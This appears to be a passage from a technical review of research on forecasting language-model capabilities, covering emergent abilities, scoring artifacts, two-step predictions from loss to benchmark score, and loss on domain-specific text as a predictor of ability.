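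A mechanism may also be real without giving a usable forecast. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues defend simplification by citing the ideal gas law, which ignores the movements of individual atoms. Engineers can use that law because they can measure the pressure, volume and temperature of a real gas. The corresponding quantities for a skill are its frequency, its prerequisites and the number of examples it takes to learn, and so far researchers can measure these reliably only in tasks they have built themselves. Toy tasks therefore provide good evidence for several mechanisms, but they can't yet be used to predict when a language model will learn a particular skill.

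### A forecast registered before training

None of these studies predicted the order in which a language model would learn skills before anyone had trained it. A developer could run such a test as follows:

1. Choose a large set of tasks, including combined tasks and some that no smaller model in the series can do. Fix the accuracy that counts as learning each one.
2. Estimate the frequency and prerequisites of each skill from the training text and smaller models.
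3. Publish the predicted order, and the number of training tokens at which the model should learn each task, before the run starts.
4. Train several models with different random seeds and test them at frequent intervals.
5. Repeat the training with altered data. In one version, make a chosen skill ten times rarer. In another, remove most of the text that teaches the parts of a combined task but keep the examples of the combination.

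The altered training runs would distinguish between the theories. Making a skill ten times rarer in the training data would show whether learning it is delayed tenfold, as in the quantization model, or by less, as in the Domino model. If frequency alone determines the order in which skills are learned, removing the text that teaches the parts of a combined task should hardly affect learning of the whole. If prerequisites matter as much as they do in the parity experiments of Michaud and colleagues, the model may never learn the combined task.

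The forecast would also have to be more accurate than simply assuming that the new model will learn tasks in the same order as earlier models did. Liu and colleagues' average correlation of 0.81 suggests that this assumption would often work well. But it can't be used for tasks that no earlier model has learned, so the theory's forecasts for those tasks would be the most important part of the test.

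## Smooth loss and sudden jumps in test scores

In the quantization model, a sudden gain in ability is a real change in the network. But a test score can also jump while ability improves steadily, because of the rule used to score the test. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many reported jumps arise in this way.

### The 2022 claim and the 2023 reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities from published results. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. On MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. Extrapolating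 from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted these gains.

Flat scores could also mislead developers about why a model was failing. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

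Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring could partly explain the jumps. On six of the tasks, the loss on correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. But the loss did not show at what scale the scores would rise, and some jumps came on multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the point about scoring into a general objection. If an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, the whole answer is right with a probability of about p^L. For ten tokens, this gives:

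| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Perfect ten-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising the probability of each correct token from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the loss by only 0.17 nats per token but raises the share of perfect answers from 11 to 60 percent. At a probability of 0.50, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test.

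They tested this on multiplication and addition problems with GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted the tokens that needed correcting instead of requiring a perfect answer, the models improved gradually. When they still required a perfect answer but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced an apparent jump in a family of image classifiers that improved steadily on single images, by giving a point only for several correct classifications in a row.

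The formula assumes that errors are independent and that all tokens are equally hard. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that real errors are not independent. Differences in difficulty can also make the formula inaccurate. If a model gets 60 percent of tokens right on half of the questions and every token right on the other half, its average is 80 percent, but it answers about 50 percent of the questions perfectly, not the 11 percent the formula gives. Schaeffer and his colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but they state that they are not ruling out emergent abilities.

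### From log-likelihood to a multiple-choice score

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because a long answer is not what makes them strict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how such a score comes about, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. The calculation has four stages:

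1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is its loss with the sign reversed.
2. Convert it into a probability, out of everything the model could have written.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Award a point if that share is the largest.

At each stage, they measured how closely each question's result followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage leaves rank correlations unchanged because it keeps the models in the same order. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40 percent at the third stage and fell further at the fourth. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

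The third stage does so much damage because it brings in the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 equally among three wrong options, it scores a point, but if it puts all 0.6 on one of them, it scores nothing. A larger model can therefore be better at predicting the correct answer and still lose the point, as in this invented example:

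| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong option | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Loss on the correct option (nats) | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 33% |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

In the real data, the probabilities of the correct and wrong options usually both rose with compute, perhaps because larger models are better at identifying plausible answers. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out over many questions, so a forecaster would need a separate trend for each wrong option of each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues left open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends reliably.

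This result also weakens the case for a remedy from 2023, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the options' shares and the ideal answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest). The score changes continuously, and using it had made some of the reported jumps disappear. But it also depends on the wrong options' shares, and it followed compute no better than the correct option's share did, so a continuous score can still be hard to forecast.

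### Abilities that start at a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that scoring methods alone don't explain the jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved during training on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then improved gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

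For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent. A model can approach that value by becoming less confident in wrong guesses, without learning any answers. Du and colleagues did not report a continuous measure for GSM8K, where a long chain of reasoning has to end in the right number, so exact-match scoring could explain that threshold.

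A forecaster who knew the loss threshold could use a scaling law to convert it into a model size or an amount of compute. But researchers can only locate the threshold after a model has crossed it. The value of 2.2 also can't be applied to other developers' models, because their losses are not directly comparable.

### What moves the threshold

Later experiments confirm that changing the metric does not remove every jump, but they also show that the threshold is not a fixed property of the task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The jump on MMLU survived the switch to the Brier score, but it became much smoother when they stopped asking the model to pick from four listed options and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer as a continuation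 of the question. Much of the jump therefore seems to come from learning to choose from a list rather than from gaining knowledge. The continuous measures that Du and colleagues used would not reveal this, because they kept the original question format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned the older models on questions from other multiple-choice tests. The more examples the models saw, the less pretraining compute they needed before their MMLU scores rose above chance:

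| Fine-tuning examples | Pretraining compute at which scores start to rise (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 |

The threshold fell by a factor of about 23, although the fine-tuning took very little compute compared with pretraining. Scores also became easier to forecast. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63 percent of their variation before fine-tuning and 95 percent after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Results for GSM8K were similar. Fine-tuning small models on a task before testing them may therefore be a practical way to forecast some abilities. A threshold measured on base models may also be far too high for fine-tuned versions of them.

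Random variation between training runs can also produce sudden jumps in scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

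They found the same split on MMLU. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters 80 times and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, and the rest scored 25 percent or more. The copies also fell into two groups by their loss on correct answers. With a model three times as large, every copy learned the format.

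If this holds for full training runs, testing a few small models can't rule out an ability at that scale. If 10 percent of runs succeed, there is a 73 percent chance that three runs all fail.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that models of different sizes trained on a toy recall task gained each ability at about the same loss, with a partial exception for the smallest. This supports the idea of a loss threshold. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that switched abruptly between ways of generalizing during pretraining. The switches also appeared in the models' probabilities, while scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. Such switching would conflict with a loss threshold, which assumes that an ability stays once it has appeared.

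### Choosing a measure in advance

After a test score jumps, researchers can often find some quantity that had been improving all along, but a forecaster has to choose that quantity before the jump. This is easy for addition, where the correct answer is known and the forecaster can measure the probability a small model assigns to it. It is harder for tasks that have many acceptable solutions, or no solution that anyone has written down.

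Patel and colleagues tested how well such a choice works on their six hard benchmarks. They gave each model worked solutions and measured its predictions token by token, since a model that can't solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps. They calculated 80 measures, such as how often the model's most likely token matched the solution, with extra weight on rare tokens. The best single measure, picked after seeing the scores, had an average rank correlation of only 0.62 with them. When they chose a measure using some benchmarks and tested it on others, the correlation was 0.54. A learned combination of the measures reached 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

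So a measure chosen in advance can work, but this one required other benchmarks on which the models' scores already differed. Stronger models wrote the worked solutions, and that would not be possible for an ability that no model has yet. Human experts could write them instead, though for some dangerous tasks a detailed solution would itself be hazardous. The experiment also ranked existing models, which is easier than predicting the scale at which a future model will first succeed.

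### When only the whole task counts

For many dangerous tasks, the strict scoring rule is the relevant one. An attack on a computer network that fails at the last step may do no damage. Real but gradual improvement in the individual steps can therefore produce a real and rapid rise in completed attacks. If an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each with a probability of 0.90, the attack succeeds 12 percent of the time. At 0.99, it succeeds 82 percent of the time.

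Retries can make a model dangerous sooner. If an attacker can tell whether an attempt has worked and can repeat it ten times, a 12 percent chance of success rises to about 72 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. A skilled person could also carry out the steps that the model gets wrong.

Small errors in the forecast for each step become large errors in the forecast for the whole task. If the forecast for each of the 20 steps is 0.95, give or take 0.03, the predicted success rate is anywhere from 19 to 67 percent. The average can also hide a step that the model can't do at all. If a model always completes 19 steps and never completes the other one, its average is 0.95 and the formula predicts a 36 percent success rate, but the model will always fail the task. If it then learns the missing skill, its success rate goes from zero to 100 percent while its average per-step accuracy rises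 by only five points.

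## Two-step forecasts from loss to benchmark scores

Developers would like to know how a model will score on benchmarks before they pay to train it. Loss is the quantity they can forecast best, so the usual method predicts the loss first and then converts it into a score. It needs a set of small models, trained with the recipe planned for the large one:

1. Fit a scaling law to the losses of the small models, and use it to predict the loss of the large one.
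2. Test the small models on the benchmark, and fit a curve that gives the score for any loss.
3. Read the large model's score off the curve at its predicted loss.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, measured loss on general web text and used an exponential curve for the error rate, averaged over many tests:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

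Here L is the loss, ε is the error rate of a very weak model, k sets how far the error rate falls as the loss improves, and γ sets how fast it falls. The rule that a ten-token answer is right with probability p^10 is the special case where ε = k = 1 and γ = 10.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast single tests. Instead of general loss they used task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers to the test's own questions, divided by the length of the answers in bytes. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to it and converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

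score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

- b is the score from guessing.
- a is the room for improvement above b.
- L0 is the loss at which a model has made half of that improvement.
- k sets how steep the curve is.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which task loss leaves out. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes these probabilities, but its forecasts for MMLU were off by 18 to 20 percent, compared with about 1 percent for plain task loss. The probabilities of wrong options may be hard to extrapolate, which would explain the larger error.

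### How errors grow in the second step

A steep curve turns a small error in the loss into a larger error in the score. Suppose guessing scores 25 percent, a perfect model scores 100 percent, k is 10 and L0 is 0.80. A model with a loss of 0.80 then scores 62.5 percent. If the forecast puts its loss about 4 percent too high, at 0.83, the predicted score is 56.9 percent, which is 9 percent too low. Near the flat ends of the curve, the same error in the loss would barely change the predicted score.

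The curve itself is hard to fit if all the small models score close to chance. These two invented curves are almost identical at high losses:

| Loss | Score if k = 10 and L0 = 0.80 | Score if k = 7 and L0 = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| 1.3 | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| 1.2 | 26.3% | 26.4% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 42.5% |

Even on a test with 10,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25 percent is about 0.4 percentage points. A developer whose small models have losses of 1.2 or more therefore couldn't tell the curves apart, and wouldn't know whether to expect 42 or 62 percent at a loss of 0.8.

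Gadre and colleagues found that their forecast depended heavily on the largest model used in the fit. They fitted their curve to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The forecast was off by 0.05 percent, but by 10.64 percent when they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit.

The loss forecast also becomes less reliable the further it extrapolates. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed close to the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely, and far enough beyond the data, the forecast depends mostly on that estimate.

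Bhagia and colleagues measured the errors separately for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the table, the middle column shows how far the sigmoid missed when they gave it the model's actual loss:

| Test | Error in predicted loss | Error in score, given the actual loss | Error in score, both steps chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
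| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, the predicted loss was too high and the loss-to-score curve gave too low a score, so the errors added up. On BoolQ and Winogrande, the errors from the two steps partly cancelled. A forecast can therefore be accurate because its errors happen to offset each other, which may not happen with the next model.

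Some of these failures were foreseeable. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest small model fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a run. Across ten tests, this fluctuation correlated with the sigmoid's error at 0.82. They left BoolQ and Winogrande out of their main results because both were noisy.

### Forecasts and their results

The best-known early forecast did not chain the two fits. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one fit of loss to compute and a separate fit of coding ability to compute. For the loss on its own internal code, OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was highly accurate. For coding ability it used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted

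−(average of ln pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is compute and the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a given problem. OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended, using only information from before it began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and describes most of the others as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

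The forecast extrapolated impressively far, but it avoided the hardest part of the problem. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI also predicted the average logarithm of the solve rate instead of the score. If a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, its score is 50 percent, but the average logarithm corresponds to 30 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

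Gadre and colleagues combined both steps in 2024, using 104 models trained on three datasets. Their forecast of a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error used 20 times less compute than the model itself. Forecasting loss took much less compute. They predicted a model's loss to within 0.7 percent using 300 times less compute than its training required.

The average covered 17 tests, chosen from 46 because at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance on them. Forecasts of this average were off by 0.05 to 2.9 percent across the three datasets. Forecasts for individual tests were far worse. For the model trained on RedPajama, forecasts of the error rates on four tests were off by 5 to 26 percent, and for the other two datasets, forecasts of the error rate on HellaSwag were off by about 80 percent. Misses in opposite directions presumably cancel in the average.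 This helps when comparing training recipes, but anyone concerned about a particular ability needs the individual forecast.

Meta also made a two-step forecast in 2024, for Llama 3. According to Bhagia and colleagues, it predicted the loss on correct answers from compute, then used a sigmoid to convert that loss to accuracy on a single test, ARC-Challenge. Meta reported that the forecast extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude in compute and slightly underestimated its largest model's score. One success on one test is weak evidence for the method in general, especially as Bhagia and colleagues' own main forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge.

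Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the optimal amount of text under Hoffmann's rule. They then forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models on eight tests. The 7-billion-parameter model had used about 80 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder, and the 13-billion-parameter model about 200 times as much. The whole ladder used less than 1 percent of the two models' combined compute. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, the forecasts were within 2 points of the actual scores. The average error over all eight tests was about 4 points.

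For ARC-Challenge, forecasting from general loss on web text instead of task loss would have reduced the error from 16.9 to 1.4 percent. For HellaSwag, it would have increased the error. Bhagia and colleagues generally recommend task loss, since web text may have little in common with a new task. They also posed the questions in a format that suits small models, comparing the loss on each full answer. People usually quote MMLU scores for a different format, in which the model picks a letter from a list. Models learn to do this only at several billion parameters, and the ladder could not forecast it well.

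### Which tests are predictable

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined all 46 of Gadre and colleagues' tests. Scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple curve. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to fit, or showed no trend.

The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Ten of the tests appeared in a second study that trained models on some of the same datasets, and three behaved differently there. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved steadily in the second study, which used more answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. So better measurements might make some of the 28 irregular tests predictable, and some of the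 18 predictable ones might not stay that way.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* *Training*, argue that the problem lies in the detour through loss, because it adds the errors of two fits. They fit the score directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The formula has the same form as OpenAI's. If α is 0.2, for example, ten times as much compute raises a score of 50 percent to 65 percent.

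They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to those trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and used it to predict the scores of those trained with more. The direct fit had a mean relative error of 1.96 percent, compared with 6.35 percent for a two-step forecast with a sigmoid. That comparison makes the direct method look somewhat more accurate than it is. In another set of results from the same paper, covering all 12 benchmarks, the direct fit had an average error of 4.7 percent, with 9.7 percent on GSM8K and 13.4 percent on a coding test called LBPP.

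Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they predicted scores from parameters and training tokens in a single step, they missed by more than 30 points on average. The two experiments are hard to compare because Krajewski and colleagues had many more runs and extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute of the runs in the fit, whereas Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much further to reach their OLMo 2 targets. A direct fit may well be better for short extrapolations if there are plenty of runs to fit. It can also work for much longer ones, as OpenAI showed for selected problems from one coding test, but Krajewski and colleagues did not test their formula that far.

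Krajewski and colleagues disagree with Lourie, Hu and Cho less than the papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks, kept one training recipe, and left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They state that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks. When they trained on web text alone, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. Both papers are therefore compatible with the view that forecasts work where small models already improve steadily. They disagree mainly about how often that happens, which depends on which benchmarks are chosen.

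Another approach uses no fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a small neural network to predict the rest of an accuracy curve from its beginning, using 9,504 curves from 144 training runs and 66 tests. The network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids fitted to each test, even though the sigmoid forecasts used the model's true future loss. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 77.6 percent.

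Most of this gain seems to come from using data from the start of the run. On HellaSwag, the sigmoid missed by 4.0 points. A version of the network given only earlier accuracies missed by 0.9, and adding the probabilities of individual tokens reduced this to 0.5. But the network needs the first 20 percent of a run to forecast the rest, so it covers a fivefold increase in training and can't help anyone decide whether to start a run. Developers without runs of their own can also fit curves to other developers' models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with thousands of models.

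### Equal loss and unequal ability

Every two-step forecast assumes that models with the same loss will have the same score. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, credits the evidence for this to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who also varied the training settings and the tokenizer. That evidence covers only models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues checked the assumption on two versions of the transformer that normalize their internal values at different points. On several easy tests, both versions followed the same curve of accuracy against loss.

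Changing the pretraining data can change the relationship between loss and benchmark score. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture from several sources. When they measured loss on C4, both groups had the same HellaSwag scores at the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models looked much better, scoring higher at the same or even a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which dataset looked better. This is probably because a model can be poor at predicting code and still be good at everyday English. A developer who changes the data mixture between the small runs and the large one therefore has to refit the conversion from loss to score.

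Models trained on the same data to the same loss can still differ in ability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), Liu, Xie and colleagues produced such models by either training on after the loss had stopped improving, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm. The better models were in flatter regions, where small changes to their parameters raised the loss less. These differences appeared where the loss had already reached its minimum and so could no longer distinguish between models. Large runs on fresh text usually end while the loss is still falling, which may be why the link between loss and ability holds better in those runs.

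Flatness does not always help predict benchmark scores. It failed to do so in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026), a study of models with up to 204 million parameters that were trained on molecules written as text and tested on 36 prediction tasks. Larger models had lower loss and usually did better on the tasks. Longer training also lowered the loss, but the scores of fine-tuned models soon stopped improving. When the researchers froze the model and trained only a simple output layer, longer training tended to make the results worse on 26 of the 36 tasks. Models with the same loss could therefore differ in ability, depending on whether they reached it through size or longer training. These were small, specialized models that learned to fill in masked tokens, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language models.

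### Tests on which small models score at chance

Forecasters can't fit a curve relating loss to benchmark score if no small model scores above chance. Researchers have tried to get a usable signal from such models by fine-tuning them, sampling their answers many more times, and measuring how well they predict worked solutions.

Fine-tuning on a task lowers the scale at which models' scores on it start to rise, as the MMLU experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this effect for forecasting in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of task data, recorded where scores began to rise for each amount, and extrapolated the trend to models without fine-tuning. On tests where larger open models had already jumped in score, including MMLU and GSM8K, the method could in some cases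 predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would score above chance. It requires training examples of the task, and it mainly forecasts when an ability will appear rather than how good it will become.

Sampling many answers per question can measure success rates on tasks that a small model solves too rarely for an ordinary test to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has the model answer each question repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

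They also derived a formula for how this rate should grow. Suppose the loss on every token of the correct answer shrinks towards zero as 1/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. The losses add up to c/N^α, so the probability of producing the whole answer is

e^(−c/N^α)

This formula again has the same form as OpenAI's, but uses parameters instead of compute. Because questions differ in difficulty, Hu and colleagues recommend fitting the formula to each question separately and averaging the results.

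They used these methods to predict the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, and the forecast was off by only 0.05 percent. But the extrapolation was short, because the series also included a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the target model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the smaller one.

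Resampling needs an automatic way to check answers, and it works only on tasks where guesses are almost never right. On a test with four options, lucky guesses would far outnumber the rare real successes. Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which success rose faster than the formula predicts, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. Forecasts from small models would be too low on such tasks, and underestimating an ability is more dangerous than overestimating it if the ability is harmful.

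Proxy metrics don't require sampling. Patel and colleagues calculate theirs from a model's predictions on worked solutions, for example by measuring how highly it ranks each correct token. These metrics improve smoothly during training, even while the model fails the task. When extrapolated from early checkpoints in a run, they forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

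Researchers can also use the same measures to choose between datasets. Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict how 25 datasets would rank by the score of a billion-parameter model trained on each. Testing small models directly took about 10,000 times as much compute to rank the datasets equally well. That saving applies to ranking the datasets, which is easier than predicting the score a model trained on any of them will reach.

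## Held-out loss on text from one domain

General web text covers thousands of subjects, so the average loss on it says little about any one of them. An obvious alternative is to measure a model's loss on text from a single domain, such as computer code or mathematics, and treat it as a measure of ability in that domain. Unlike the task loss that Bhagia and colleagues used, this requires no test questions with known answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

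1. Collect text from the domain that is newer than the training data of every model in the comparison, so that no model can have memorized it.
2. Give every model the same amount of preceding text to work from, since more context makes prediction easier.
3. Add up the loss and divide it by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.
4. Test the same models on benchmarks from the domain, and calculate how closely the scores follow the loss.

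The third step is necessary because models split text into tokens differently. The standard measure is

bits per character = (loss per token / ln 2) × (tokens / characters)

Dividing a loss in nats per token by ln 2 converts it to bits per token, and dividing that by the average number of characters per token gives bits per character. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and averages 4 characters per token, while another has a loss of 2.2 nats and averages 4.6 characters. The first model's loss is 0.72 bits per character and the second's is 0.69, so the second predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. A compression program using a model's probabilities could store the text in about that many bits per character, which is why some researchers describe low loss as good compression.

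Other researchers divide by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. For English the two measures are nearly the same, but *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes that a character takes two bytes in Arabic script and three in Chinese or Hindi. Researchers can therefore use bits per byte to compare models on the same text, but not to compare how well one model predicts different languages.

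### Loss and scores across public models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the idea in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, comparing 31 public base models from many developers on 12 benchmarks. For each of three domains, they collected at least about 100 million characters of text from the second half of 2023 or shortly before: web pages for knowledge and common sense, mostly Python code from GitHub for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens.

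Average scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each domain, where −1 would be a perfect line. The overall scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 points. Most single benchmarks also followed the pattern, including TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge (−0.95), and MMLU (−0.89). About 3 million characters of text were enough for a stable result, so the measurement takes little compute.

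The strength of the correlation depended on the text used to measure loss. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. When models solved mathematical word problems by writing programs, their scores correlated more strongly with loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with loss on either alone.

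But the relationship may not be linear for stronger models. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear correlation when they repeated the coding test on several newer code models. They then collected 17 million characters of code in nine programming languages from repositories created between May and November 2024, used a wider set of coding tasks, and briefly trained every model on about 5,000 examples to fix the format of its answers. Formatting alone had been a serious problem. One small model returned 136 empty answers on a Python test before this training and 1 afterwards.

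With these changes, the logarithm of the average score correlated strongly with bits per character (−0.956). Equal reductions in bits per character therefore multiply the score by the same factor, so a straight line fitted to weaker models would underestimate the scores of stronger ones. This curve can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent. The fit was clearly worse for individual tasks, such as repairing faulty code, and for the database language SQL.

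Part of the agreement in both studies probably comes from scale. Larger models trained on more text tend to be better at nearly everything, so loss on almost any reasonable text will correlate with almost any score if the models differ enough in size. Huang and colleagues' models ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Their weaker results for mismatched text suggest that the domain matters too. But a correlation across such a wide range does not show that loss can distinguish between two models of similar overall quality.

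In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) measured the loss of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 websites. For each site, they calculated how well the models' ranking by loss matched their ranking on a benchmark. They used these results to choose training text, on the theory that if better models predict a site's text more accurately, training on that text should help.

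In a later experiment that used the average score on 22 benchmarks, the coefficients for unfiltered web text ranged from −0.07 to 0.32. The coefficient is based on differences in percentile rank, and two random percentiles differ by a third on average. If the published values use the scale of the paper's derivation, the maximum is therefore about 0.33, and the best sites gave nearly the same ranking as the benchmarks. In a collection that other researchers had filtered for quality, every site had a coefficient between 0.23 and 0.33. Loss on good text of almost any kind seems to follow a broad average of benchmarks, which again suggests that much of the correlation reflects general quality.

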